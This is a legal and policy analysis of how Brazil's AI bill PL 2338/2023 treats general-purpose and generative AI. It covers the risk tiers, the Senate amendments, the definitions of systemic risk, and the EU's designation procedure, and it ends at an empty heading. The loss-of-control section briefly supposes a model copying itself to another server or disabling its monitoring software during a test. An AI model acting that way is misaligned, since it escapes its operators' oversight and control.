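# How Brazil's AI bill treats general-purpose and generative AI outside its high-risk list

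## Brazil's AI bill and how it sorts AI by risk

PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) is Brazil's main proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence. It would ban a few kinds of AI, attach duties to others according to their use, and give legal rights to anyone affected by an AI system. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) write in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill after a year of work by a committee of jurists. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, which contributed to the jurists' draft and publicly supports the bill. The Senate passed a rewritten version on 10 December 2024, with four senators voting against, and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The bill was still in the Chamber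 in late August 2026, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) named the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as its rapporteur, the member who prepares the text for a vote.

Article 1 exempts private use with no economic purpose, national defence, research and testing before a system reaches the market, and services that only store or carry data. A network of public bodies, the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), would supervise everything else. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the network. The "sectoral authorities", meaning the federal regulators of fields such as health, telecoms and banking, would police AI in their own fields.

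Two versions of the Senate's wording are easy to confuse. Senate rapporteur Eduardo Gomes presented a committee text in *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December 2024. Two days later the committee accepted one more amendment, which leaves rules on the circulation of online content to separate legislation, and the full Senate then made a drafting change to article 44. The revised final text, from Brazil's National Congress (2024), has the same article numbers as the committee text up to article 13, and the wording of article 14 before the Chamber also matches the committee text. The committee text is the source for the wording of article 15 onward.

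### The three tiers

The bill's top tier, "excessive risk", covers what article 13 forbids. The article bans developing or using AI to push people into behaviour that damages their health or safety, to exploit their vulnerabilities to the same end, to predict offending from someone's personality or past conduct, or to produce child sexual abuse material. It also bans autonomous weapons and, where it is illegitimate or disproportionate, universal social scoring by public bodies. Live biometric identification at a distance in public places is banned too, with four exceptions for police work and searches for missing people. To catch a crime in progress, a face-recognition camera must already be scanning everyone who walks past. CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which brings together government, business and civil society, argued in a 2026 technical note that the exceptions could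 undo the ban.

The bill's next tier after banned uses is high risk. Article 14 lists twelve high-risk purposes, including screening job applicants, selecting students for admission, assisting medical diagnosis where there is a relevant risk to the patient, and deciding who may enter the country. Under article 15, the SIA can add uses that meet at least one of eleven criteria, such as how reversible the harm is or whether the system significantly affects a vulnerable group. Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis before it does so. Gomes defended this open list partly on competition grounds, arguing that a closed list would give firms whose risky uses legislators had not foreseen an unfair advantage over firms whose uses were listed. Credit scoring is not among the twelve purposes, although Brazilian credit bureaus score the whole population, and CGI.br wants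 the Chamber to add it.

All other AI falls into a residual tier with no article of its own. Under article 5, people affected by such a system have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine, a right to privacy and data protection, and a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. CGI.br points out that other Brazilian laws already contain some of these obligations. Whatever the system's tier, everyone in the supply chain must also keep systems secure under article 17 and report serious security incidents under article 42. CGI.br therefore slightly understates the requirements when it describes the article 5 obligations as the only ones for AI that is not high-risk, general-purpose or generative. Most of the bill's detailed duties begin at the high-risk tier.

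The company itself first decides which tier its system belongs in, through a simplified self-assessment before release or use that the bill calls a preliminary assessment. Article 12 makes this optional for AI systems in general. A company that carries one out may get credit for it when an authority sets penalties, and may get priority in conformity assessments. CGI.br considers it contradictory to make the assessment optional when it determines whether a system is legal and which duties apply. It proposes replacing "may" with "must", with a lighter version for small firms. Gomes had described the change from compulsory procedure to good practice as a concession to economic freedom. The competent authority can reclassify a system after hearing the company, and a sectoral authority can request an assessment, but each must first know about the system.

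### Risk attaches to the use

The bill sorts AI systems by how they are used. The opening words of article 14 apply the high-risk label to an AI system "employed [*empregado*] for the following purposes and contexts of use", without mentioning the system's size or technique. A program that summarises documents is in the residual tier while an office uses it for meeting minutes, but it becomes high-risk if the office starts using it to summarise and rank job applications, even though its code is unchanged.

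Under the last paragraph of article 14, a listed use is not high-risk if the system serves only as an intermediate technology that neither influences nor determines the result, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common file format for a human recruiter would probably qualify for this exception, but software that ranks the CVs would probably not, because the ranking influences the result even if the recruiter makes the final choice.

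Gomes kept to this reasoning when senators proposed three amendments to the bill. Under the bill, a company that substantially modifies someone else's AI system, or changes its purpose, takes on the duties of the system's developer. The amendments would have removed these duties for companies that only change the purpose. Gomes rejected them because a new purpose can by itself alter the level of risk.

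There is a good case for regulating AI by its use. A hiring tool can do the same damage whether it runs on a large neural network or a much simpler statistical model, and a rule about hiring tools will outlast current technology. This approach also spares the large amount of software that is harmless. The drawback is that someone has to be able to say what a system is for.

### Developer, distributor, deployer

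The bill divides the supply chain into three roles. The developer (*desenvolvedor*) develops an AI system, or has it developed, to market it or use it in a service under its own name. The distributor (*distribuidor*) makes a system available for someone else to deploy. The deployer (*aplicador*, or "applicator" in some translations) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit. All three can be people or organisations, public or private, and developers and distributors count as such even if they charge nothing.

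Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and an employer buys the tool for its own hiring. The employer is the deployer. The software firm is a developer because it puts the tool on the market under its own brand, even though it did not train the underlying model. The model company is also a developer, but of the model rather than the tool. A reseller that passed the tool on to employers unchanged would be a distributor.

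The definitions partly overlap. The software firm makes its tool available for others to deploy, which sounds like distribution, and it uses the model company's product for its own benefit, which sounds like deployment. Article 4 leaves part of this to later regulation. But the ranking tool is high-risk once someone uses it to screen candidates, because that use is on the list in article 14.

### What high-risk status brings

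Article 6 gives the applicant whom the tool ranks last the right to an explanation of the system's decision, recommendation or prediction, the right to contest it and ask for a review, and the right to have a human review the decision. The explanation must be free, in plain language and given within a reasonable time. Trade secrets can limit what it includes, and the right to human review depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. Article 8 separately requires human supervision of the system while it runs, but excuses companies that can show this is impossible or disproportionately difficult, provided they put effective alternatives in place.

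The governance duties in article 18 differ by role:

- The employer, as deployer, must document the relevant stages of the system's life, test its reliability and safety, check its results for unlawful discrimination and record how far humans supervised them.
- The software firm, as developer, must keep a record of its own governance measures so that it can give the employer the information it needs. It must also log the system's operation, test its safety, and supply what people need to interpret its results.
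- A distributor must verify that the system complies before it goes on the market.

Developers and deployers must both act against discriminatory bias that arises from the system's use. Everyone in the chain must also cooperate, subject to trade secret protection. Article 18 sets the standard at "reasonable efforts", and sectoral authorities can relax or waive some of the duties.

The most demanding requirement is the algorithmic impact assessment, which analyzes how a system affects fundamental rights and what measures would prevent, reduce or reverse the harm. Article 25 requires it of the developer or deployer who places a system on the market whenever the system or its use is high-risk, in proportion to that company's part in the chain. Companies must complete the assessment before release and update it over the system's life. It must weigh the risks and benefits to rights and judge whether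 the measures against harm work. The developer shares it with the sectoral authority, and its conclusions, apart from trade secrets, are published in a database that the ANPD would run. If a serious and unexpected risk to people's rights emerges after release, the company that learns of it must immediately tell the authority and the other firms in the chain.

High-risk status could also affect liability in court, because a system's degree of risk is one of the criteria in article 36 for deciding which liability regime applies to the damage it causes.

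It is unclear whether Article 19 applies only to high-risk systems. The article requires a marker in synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or significantly altered) so that others can check where it came from. Its wording covers any system that generates such content, but it is in the section on high-risk systems, and CGI.br reads it as limited to them. That reading would exclude most image generators.

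### Where a general-purpose model fits

The bill defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is built on a model trained with large-scale data and can do many different tasks, including tasks it was not specifically developed or trained for. Some of the developer's customers will use such a system to write advertising copy or translate menus, and others will build it into tools for sorting patients or job applicants. On the day the model is released, nobody has yet used it for any of these tasks. Article 14 sorts systems by purpose, but a general-purpose system has no single purpose.

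Extending the high-risk list to cover general-purpose models would not help much. If a model counted as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, every capable model would be high-risk, and the tier would no longer separate riskier systems from the rest. If it counted as ordinary AI until a customer used it for a listed purpose, the duties would fall mainly on the software firm that built the hiring product and the employer that used it. Neither chose the training data or can easily examine the model for faults. The company that made the model can easily examine it, but would have little more to do than the residual tier requires. Any fault in the model would affect every product built on it, and each deployer would have to find it separately.

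Some harms also involve no listed purpose. CGI.br cites Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced sexualised images of women and children without their consent on a large scale. The company presents Grok as a general assistant, so CGI.br argues that it falls outside the bans in article 13, most of which depend on a system's purpose. Developers must take measures to curb forbidden uses of their systems. CGI.br considers this duty too weak and proposes that repeated, proven failure to meet it could itself put a system in the excessive-risk tier.

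Zanatta and Rielli read the bans more broadly. In their view, article 13 already forbids distributing language models that can imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour, and they cite the death of a 14-year-old in the United States after compulsive use of a chatbot. CGI.br's narrower reading seems closer to the text, because the words "for the purpose of" govern the relevant items. That reading is still open to some doubt, because the item on exploiting vulnerabilities mentions a system's effect as well as its purpose.

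The bill sets separate duties, in articles 29 to 33, for developers of general-purpose AI and generative AI. It defines generative AI as models specifically meant to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. The heavier of these duties apply when a general-purpose or generative system carries "systemic risk", meaning potential adverse effects with a significant impact on fundamental rights.

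## How separate duties for general models entered the bill, 2023 to 2024

The bill of May 2023, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), had only one rule on general-purpose AI. Article 13 required the provider of any AI system (roughly the "developer" of later drafts) to carry out a preliminary assessment before release. Providers of general-purpose systems had to include "the intended purposes or applications" in that assessment, with reference to the high-risk list, then in article 17.

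The purposes a provider stated for a new language model initially determined whether it was high-risk. If the provider listed translation and drafting, the model stayed out of the high-risk tier because neither was on the high-risk list, but if it listed recruitment, the model was high-risk. The authority could reclassify a system and order an algorithmic impact assessment, and a fraudulent or incomplete self-assessment could lead to penalties. But a provider that honestly listed the purposes it had in mind had met the rule, even if its customers later used the model for something else.

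Pacheco's bill did not define general-purpose AI and had no rules on generative AI. It defined AI systems as producing "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which describes a credit-scoring program much better than an image generator. It mentioned "systemic risks" only in a list of principles, where the phrase referred to the uses and unforeseen effects of AI systems in general.

Timing probably explains much of this. The committee of jurists that wrote the draft began work in February 2022 and published its proposal on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) recounted this history in a note for Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups that supported the bill. They warned that generative AI was developing faster than regulators could respond, and that tools such as ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 could spread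 disinformation, reproduce discriminatory bias and weaken people's autonomy and critical thinking. They gave generative AI its own chapter but did not include it among the four subjects they considered most in need of further debate: facial recognition, public security, the supervisory authority and excessive risk.

### The first duties on models, April to June 2024

The separate duties first appeared in a preliminary text that the Senate rapporteur released on 25 April 2024. Instituto Alana's *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024) presents that text alongside the changes that the institute, a children's-rights organisation, wanted. The rapporteur's text defined general-purpose AI systems, generative AI and "foundation models", meaning models trained on large-scale data that others can adapt to many tasks.

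A new section of the draft set duties for developers of foundation and general-purpose models to meet before release. They had to show, through testing that involved independent experts, that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and the democratic process. They also had to set up a quality management system, enter foundation models in an official database and keep technical documents for ten years. Companies that offered a foundation model as a service had to cooperate with the firms building on it. They were exempt if they handed over the model with full information or restricted the service so that those firms could comply without help.

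These duties did not depend on a high-risk use or on systemic risk, a term that did not yet have a legal definition. Article 1 exempted private, non-commercial use and most open formats from the bill, but neither exemption applied to the new section, so a developer that gave its model away under an open-source licence had the same duties as one that sold it.

Much of this list follows, in places almost word for word, the duties for foundation models that the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add to the EU's AI Act. This fits the reason the rapporteur gave for the change. In his June 2024 report, *Parecer*, Gomes (2024) described the rules on general-purpose systems as one of several innovations meant to bring the bill closer to the international context. The report contains no fuller argument for them.

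Gomes said more about generative AI. He warned that synthetic images and video could make fraud easier by defeating identity checks, damage people's reputations, and deceive enough of the population to affect elections. He also wanted the bill to include parts of three other proposals before the committee, on the use of dead people's images, manipulated advertising and crimes against a person's honour. The June draft added "content" to the outputs in its definition of an AI system, which made clear that image generators and chatbots counted.

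The June draft dropped foundation models as a defined category, although its article on cooperation still mentioned "foundational systems". It also removed the duty to enter models in an official database and replaced the two fixed exceptions to cooperation with criteria for future regulation. It kept the demanding testing rule, including the involvement of independent experts, and the ten-year retention period.

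The 2023 rule on purposes also returned in a stronger form, requiring developers of general-purpose systems to assess the uses they could "reasonably" expect as well as those they intended. A company selling access to a capable language model might not intend anyone to screen job applicants with it, but it would struggle to argue that it could not have expected this. The rapporteur thus tightened the use-based part of the bill while adding duties that did not depend on use.

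The June draft omitted a proposal from Instituto Alana that would have required chatbot developers to guarantee that their systems would not encourage or teach illegal behaviour, or behaviour that endangered the health or safety of users or others. The institute cited press coverage of a man who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot. The duty would have filled a gap, because private conversation is not on the high-risk list. But it was also very strict, since it had no "reasonable efforts" clause and no developer of a large language model could guarantee that the model would never produce such an answer.

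### November 2024: systemic risk becomes a filter

The rapporteur, Gomes, filed another report on 18 June and a revised text on 4 July, and the committee held further hearings in July and September. On 28 November he presented a substantially new version, which gave "systemic risk" its legal definition. He listed the term among the changes and called it a filter for specific and additional obligations on general-purpose AI.

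Article 30 now held the main list of duties, and developers of general-purpose and generative systems had to meet them only if the system carried systemic risk. The duties were also lighter than in June. Developers had to document the tests they had carried out, as far as this was appropriate and technically feasible, but no longer had to involve independent experts or demonstrate that they had reduced the risks. The bill also dropped the quality management system, the ten-year retention period and a requirement to design models for predictability, interpretability and "corrigibility", meaning how readily people can correct a system. It added a requirement to publish a summary of the training data.

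The November text kept the duty to reduce risks, which in June had applied to makers of general-purpose models. A separate article 31 now placed it on developers of any generative AI system released commercially, whether or not the system was general-purpose or carried systemic risk.

In June the preliminary assessment was compulsory for developers and deployers of all AI systems. In November it became optional for all but developers of general-purpose and generative AI, who still had to do it under article 29. Gomes gave no explicit reason for this exception, but the obvious one is that if the heaviest duties depend on systemic risk, a developer that could skip the assessment could avoid finding out whether its system carries that risk.

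The explanation accompanying the November text was very different in tone from June's, with Gomes now presenting the bill as relying more on regulation after the fact and much less on regulation in advance. He distanced it from Europe's precautionary approach, which he said critics had faulted for its disproportionate and static effects, and cited Mario Draghi's 2024 report. When he explained a wider exemption for research and testing, he said the main object of regulation was the use and application of AI systems. The text was still closer to Europe's approach than his explanation suggested, because the EU's final AI Act, which had entered into force that August, also reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with systemic risk.

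Another November change makes it harder to treat a model as high-risk because of its reach. Gomes accepted a proposal by Senator Izalci Lucas to remove large-scale implementation from the criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list. He reasoned that most AI systems are trained on large volumes of data, so the criterion could impose a heavy regulatory burden. This seems to confuse the scale of training data with the scale of use. The criterion in the 2023 bill concerned the number of people affected, the geographical extent of the system's use, and its duration and frequency, so even a small model would have met it if it assessed millions of people.

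### The amendments

The bill had six proposed amendments when the June report appeared and 198 by 3 December. Senators filed the last 49 in the five days after the November text. Most of the dispute over general models took place in those five days, although three earlier amendments also relate to it.

Senator Alessandro Vieira's amendment 14 extended the duties in article 30 from general-purpose systems to generative AI. A program that only clones voices, for example, is generative but does not perform a wide variety of tasks, so a rule on general-purpose AI alone would probably miss it. The text of 28 November already included the change, although the formal vote attached to it listed amendment 14 as rejected by default. Gomes corrected this on 3 December by listing the amendment as accepted.

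Gomes recorded in the same correction that Vieira's amendments 15 and 16 were accepted only in part. As a result, the bill now spells out what "API" means (an application programming interface, the channel through which one program uses another), which is a trivial change. The other result was a duty to write intelligible technical documentation and instructions for use. This duty cannot have originated with the amendments, because the April and June drafts already contained it in almost the same words, but its purpose changed. The documents originally had to enable firms further down the chain to meet their own legal obligations, whereas the December text requires them to give developers, distributors and deployers clarity about how the system works. The new wording covers more readers but sets a looser standard, since a document can make a system's workings clear and still omit facts that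 a deployer needs for its impact assessment.

Four of the late amendments would have limited the duties on general-purpose and generative AI to systems classed as high-risk. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed numbers 163 and 164, Izalci Lucas number 184 and Laércio Oliveira number 198. Gomes rejected all four in a single sentence, saying the text already made clear that the duties applied to systems with systemic risk.

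Senator Marcos Rogério's amendment 153 would have deleted article 31, the rule on reducing the risks of generative AI, and taken AI systems used by internet platforms off the high-risk list. Gomes accepted the second change because he found the entry on platforms too generic, and said that the bill could never be used to restrict freedom of expression. He refused to drop risks to "information integrity" from the criteria for future high-risk uses, pointing to the term's acceptance at the United Nations, Unesco and the G20. He also kept article 31 but gave no separate reason for it. His defence of information integrity covers the article's requirement that generative AI developers protect it, but not the requirement that they also look at risks to the environment.

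In June, Gomes named recommendation algorithms and generative AI as two technologies that called for greater care because of their effects on public debate. By December, the bill no longer listed the platforms' systems as high-risk, but it still had a separate article on generative AI.

The December text also narrowed one of the bill's bans in favour of companies that make general models. The November draft banned any AI system that made it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, and Gomes had stressed that the ban applied regardless of the developer's intent. Read literally, this could have outlawed a general image model capable of producing such material, even if its maker had tried to prevent it. Five days later, Gomes placed the ban under the heading of systems built "with the purpose" of enabling such material. That wording protects makers of general tools from a standard that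 was almost impossible to meet, but it probably also exempts a developer who knows the model can produce such material and does little to prevent it.

Senator Nelsinho Trad had proposed rules on "interactive AI", but Gomes put them off. He agreed that the subject was important but considered it too complex and fast-moving to settle then. Instead, he responded with a general clause, article 78, under which the SIA would periodically study whether the law needs updating.

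### Should the law regulate uses or models?

The December vote records what the four amendments would have done but not the arguments for them. There is still a serious case for limiting the duties to high-risk systems, and the rapporteur himself had supplied some of its premises. If the bill should mainly regulate the use of AI, and mostly after the fact, it is strange to impose duties on a developer before anyone has used its model. The same model can suggest recipes and rank patients for treatment. Only the second use calls for close supervision, and the hospital knows far more about its patients and procedures than the developer does. A developer asked to foresee every risk of a general tool may produce long documents that protect nobody.

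The argument also concerns the cost of compliance for small firms. The definition of generative AI has no minimum size, so a start-up with an app that turns photographs into cartoons would have to identify, analyse and reduce risks to fundamental rights, the environment and freedom of expression before launch. A large foreign laboratory can assign a team to this work, but the requirement could delay a small Brazilian firm's harmless product. Tying the duties to the high-risk list would at least let the firm check whether they applied.

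Supporters of duties at the model level can answer that much of the harm from generative AI involves no use on the high-risk list, as the examples in the June report show. Someone who generates a fake video to pass a bank's identity check is not using AI for recruitment, medical diagnosis or border control, and will not carry out an impact assessment. Criminal law can punish the person who is caught, but it does not oblige the developer to make the fraud harder, and Gomes had kept criminal penalties out of the bill. The developer is the only party involved that is both subject to regulation and able to build in safeguards before the harm occurs.

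The proposal to limit the special section, articles 29 to 33, to high-risk systems would also have made it largely redundant. Developers of high-risk systems already have governance duties under article 18, and the special section exists mainly for systems outside the high-risk list. Under the proposed limit, a general chatbot or image generator would have had no special duties until someone put it to a listed use, when the high-risk rules would have applied anyway.

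This is a strong objection to the four amendments, but it does not answer the complaint about small firms. A threshold based on the number of users, or an exemption for low-risk generative tools, would have addressed that complaint without returning to the high-risk list. Article 33 of the bill instead lets the authority simplify or waive the duties according to risk and the state of the technology, whereas the June draft had allowed it only to simplify them. The cartoon app may well end up exempt, but its makers would not know until the authority had written the rules.

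### Was the rapporteur right about his own text?

The answer that Gomes gave to the four amendments was that the duties already applied only to systems with systemic risk. This is correct for article 30. It is not correct for the other articles that impose duties on developers:

- Article 29 requires a preliminary assessment from every developer of general-purpose and generative AI. It could hardly be otherwise, since the assessment is how a developer finds out whether there is a systemic risk.
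- Article 31 applies to every developer that releases a generative AI system commercially.
- Article 32 requires cooperation from developers whose general-purpose or generative systems serve as a basis for other companies' services.

Suppose a small company sells access to a model that generates synthetic speech, and its assessment finds no systemic risk. The main list of duties in article 30 does not apply to the company, but it must still carry out the assessment, take measures against foreseeable risks before release, and cooperate with any firm that builds a product on the model. On 3 December Gomes softened the duty to cooperate by adding that developers need do so only "to the extent of their participation". This limits how much a developer must do but does not change which developers the duty covers.

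His answer would have been incomplete even if every article had contained the filter, because the senators wanted to replace the systemic-risk test with a high-risk test, and the two can cover different systems. A popular chatbot might seriously affect fundamental rights without being used for anything on the high-risk list. It would fall under article 30 as the Senate committee left it, but the amendments would have exempted it. A small generative tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but its effects may be too limited to count as systemic.

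The rapporteur's inaccurate statement could influence how people read the law. A company resisting article 31 might cite it as evidence that the Senate never meant to burden generative systems without systemic risk. The wording suggests otherwise, since the drafters put the systemic-risk filter in article 30 and left it out of article 31. Regulators would have good reason to follow the wording, though they could waive duties to bring the law closer to what the rapporteur described.

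The official Senate record contains no later change to articles 29, 31 and 32, so they appear to have gone to the Chamber without a systemic-risk filter. The committee's last amendment, on online content, could still affect article 31 indirectly. It had the same aim as Marcos Rogério's amendment 157, which would have required specific legislation for any rules on the circulation of online content that might affect freedom of expression. Gomes had rejected amendment 157 two days earlier. Article 31 requires developers to reduce risks to information integrity and freedom of expression. If the authority used it to try to control how synthetic political videos spread on social media, a developer could argue that the Senate had reserved that subject for another law.

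## Which models are covered and when their risk counts as systemic

Three definitions in article 4 determine whether a company has duties under articles 29 to 33. Item III defines a general-purpose AI system, item IV generative AI, and item XXX systemic risk. Senators filed 45 more amendments after the committee finished, but the full Senate adopted none of them (Senado Federal), and the definitions reached the Chamber in the committee's wording. The Chamber may still change them. Its president, Hugo Motta, said in June 2026 that deputies were still working on their version (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

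### A system in one definition, a model in the other

Item III sets no numerical threshold for the "large-scale" training data or the "wide variety" of tasks that make a system general-purpose. Its reference to others integrating such a system into further products describes these systems more than it limits the definition. ChatGPT and its rivals qualify on any reading, but the status of some smaller models is doubtful. For example, a model for Brazilian law firms might search case law, draft contracts and summarise hearings, which are distinct tasks but all within one trade.

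Item IV's list of what generative AI produces (text, images, audio, video or software code) is closed, with no "such as" before it. A model that designs proteins is hard to classify under this list, because its output is a string of letters standing for amino acids, which is text only in a very loose sense.

Both definitions depend on item I, which defines an AI system and has covered generated "content" since June 2024. ANPD (2024) had proposed that addition a month earlier, noting that the OECD and EU definitions already included it.

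The bill defines general-purpose AI as a system and generative AI as a model, but it never defines "model". Engineers usually use "model" for the trained network and "system" for the product around it, including its interface, filters, instructions and connections to other software. One model can run inside thousands of systems. The mismatch between the two definitions has at least three practical effects.

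The bill can cover firms that don't train models themselves. Suppose a start-up in Recife puts its own brand on an assistant that runs on a foreign company's model. Item III requires the assistant to be based on a model trained with large-scale data, but the start-up need not have trained that model. Marketing the assistant under its own name makes the start-up a developer, so it has to assess the assistant for systemic risk even though it can't inspect the training data.

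The foreign company might then argue that it supplies a model, not a system, since the definition of "developer" mentions only systems. Article 30 rules out that argument for its own duties, which apply even if the developer supplies the system as a standalone model or under an open-source licence. Articles 29 and 31 have no such clause. Article 31 also applies to "a generative AI system", although item IV defines generative AI as a model. Presumably the drafters meant a system that contains a generative model. That would cover a great many products, including a tool that ranks CVs and writes a two-line explanation for each.

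The mismatch also affects how an assessor adds up harm. Item XXX concerns effects that arise from "a" system, in the singular. If 500 products run on the same model and each does modest damage, none may carry systemic risk when each is assessed as a separate system. The damage adds up if the system is instead the model its maker offers to those 500 firms. This second reading seems right because, under Article 29, developers are to consider the uses they can reasonably expect, and for a company selling access to a model, those uses are its customers' products.

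### Both properties, or either?

Articles 29, 30 and 32 and the definition of systemic risk all use some form of the phrase "*de propósito geral e generativa*", general-purpose and generative. If a system needs both properties, a general-purpose system that generates nothing falls outside these provisions. If one is enough, they also reach an image generator that can do nothing else. Four examples show the difference:

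| System | General-purpose? | Generative? | Arts. 29, 30, 32 if both are needed | Arts. 29, 30, 32 if either is enough | Art. 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Yes | Yes | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Image generator with no other function | No | Yes | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Model that turns text into numbers for search, sorting and fraud detection | Yes | No | Outside | Inside | Outside |
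| Program that only scores CVs | No | No | Outside | Outside | Outside |

"Inside" means only that the provision can apply. Article 30 applies only if there is also systemic risk, and article 32 applies only if other firms build services on the system.

There is a reasonable case for requiring a system to be both general-purpose and generative. The word "and" normally requires both properties, and item XXX attaches the two adjectives to a single system. Article 31 uses "generative" alone, which suggests the drafters knew how to name one property without the other. The first duty in article 30 is to describe the "general-purpose AI model", which a plain image generator does not have. Under article 33, the authority approves codes of conduct for general-purpose systems, with no mention of generative ones. A company facing a fine could also argue that courts should read doubtful duties narrowly.

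The drafting history suggests instead that a system can be either general-purpose or generative, and it is the better guide. Amendment 14, as Gomes explained it, brought generative AI "also" under article 30. If a system had to be both, an amendment meant to widen the article would have narrowed it. The grammar is consistent with this reading. *Generativa* is feminine, so it cannot describe *sistema*, which is masculine. In article 30 it agrees with *IA*, but articles 29 and 32 omit that noun, so the adjective agrees with nothing, as if someone had added two words to a finished sentence. CGI.br also treats either property as enough, referring in its technical note to AI that is "generative or general-purpose".

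Whether a model must be both general-purpose and generative hardly matters for the best-known products, since a modern chatbot is both. It matters for narrow tools that do serious harm. CGI.br cites a 2025 survey by SaferNet Brasil, an internet-safety organisation, which found 16 cases of sexual deepfakes in schools, with 72 victims across ten states. An app that only "undresses" people in photographs is generative but has one function. If the law requires both properties, the app can never carry systemic risk, however many pupils it harms, whereas Grok, a general assistant, could carry it for producing similar images. That difference is hard to justify. Replacing *e* ("and") with *ou* ("or") in four places would remove the doubt, but it would also confirm that the maker of a harmless cartoon filter must carry out an assessment.

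### What makes a risk systemic

Almost every word of item XXX, "potential" adverse effects "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights", leaves something open.

Item XXX sets a rough threshold for severity with the word "significant", but it sets no minimum probability, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome is still a "potential" effect. CGI.br notes that people commonly understand risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, and articles 14 and 15 require regulators to weigh both when they deal with high-risk uses.

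The "and" in "individual and social" is also ambiguous. Brazil's constitution lists individual rights such as life, liberty, equality and property in article 5, and social rights such as health, education, work and housing in article 6. Read strictly, the phrase requires a system to damage rights of both kinds. A wave of frauds using cloned voices might then not qualify, because it would violate people's property and privacy but arguably no social right. More probably, the phrase covers all fundamental rights, and damage to either kind is enough.

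The bill's definition of systemic risk does not require the harm to spread, to affect many people or to come from capabilities that other models lack. One death is a significant impact on the right to life, so on a literal reading a single foreseeable suicide after conversations with a chatbot could be enough. A developer would argue that the Senate must have meant something by "systemic" and that isolated tragedies do not qualify. Both readings are arguable, but the literal one would cover almost every popular chatbot, while the developer's would cover perhaps a handful.

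A threshold would narrow that gap, but the bill sets none, whether for computation, scores on tests of dangerous abilities or number of users. It also names nobody to decide which models carry systemic risk. Article 29 leaves the first judgement to the developer, but mistakenly refers the developer to criteria in "Section I of this Chapter – High Risk". In the committee text, that section is a single general article on security and people's rights and contains no criteria. The high-risk rules are in Section III of the previous chapter, but their criteria are for high-risk uses, not systemic risk.

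The competent authority might try to overrule a developer on systemic risk by using its power to reclassify systems under article 12, but that article concerns levels of risk under "the criteria of this Chapter", which covers only excessive and high risk. The authority's best answer would be that article 29 treats systemic risk as something a preliminary assessment identifies, so the power to correct assessments should extend to systemic risk. Article 16 lets a company petition a sectoral authority if it believes its system is not high-risk, but a developer that wants an advance ruling on systemic risk has no equivalent petition.

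### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

Much of the international debate about the most capable models concerns cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and systems that their operators can no longer correct or shut down. Item XXX mentions none of these risks, so each has to qualify as systemic through its effects on fundamental rights.

A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network clearly affects the rights to life and health. Article 15 also supports treating cyber risk as systemic, because one of its criteria for new high-risk uses is high "systemic" potential for harm, with cybersecurity as an example. A counter-argument is that article 42, on serious incidents, lists interruptions of critical infrastructure separately from serious violations of fundamental rights, which suggests that the drafters saw them as different things. But an attack on a hospital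 or a water utility is both, so this objection does not help a developer in those cases. The objection is stronger when an attacker uses a model to steal a manufacturer's designs. The company loses property, but it would be hard to call that a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights.

With biological weapons, it is clear which rights are at stake but harder to link the system to the harm. A developer could argue that an epidemic arises from the person who released the pathogen, not from the chatbot that answered some of that person's questions. It could also point out that article 29 requires it to consider "reasonably expected" purposes of use and does not mention reasonably foreseeable misuse, which article 8, on human supervision, expressly includes.

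That argument is weaker than it looks. Article 29 lists what an assessment must consider, but nothing in it limits the assessment to that list, and item XXX covers potential effects whether or not anyone intended them. A general chatbot that gives real help with a weapon should therefore count. A specialised protein-design model, however dangerous, might be excluded before anyone considers its effects. It performs one family of tasks, so it is probably not general-purpose, and amino-acid sequences are not clearly among the five outputs of generative AI.

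Loss of control fits the definition worst. If a model copies itself to another server or switches off its monitoring software during a test, nobody's rights have suffered yet. An assessor has to argue that such a model might later act against its operators' wishes, that they might fail to stop it, and that people might then lose their lives, property or livelihoods. The word "potential" allows an argument with that many steps, but a developer assessing its own product can just as easily stop at the first step. The bill also exempts research and testing before release, and a company counts as a developer only if it intends to put the system on the market or use it in a service, so the definition would probably never apply to a loss of control in the laboratory before release.

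A definition based on rights can thus cover the worst outcomes, as long as people are hurt. But it provides no way to identify a dangerous ability after a test has revealed it and before anyone has used it to cause harm.

### How the EU designates a model

Under article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications).

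Article 52 sets out the rest of the procedure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria that include the model's size, test results and number of users. A model that reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU, for example, is presumed to have a high impact on the market. A developer can ask for a fresh assessment six months after designation. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

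These rules have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, without going through the full legislative process.

### The same model under both laws

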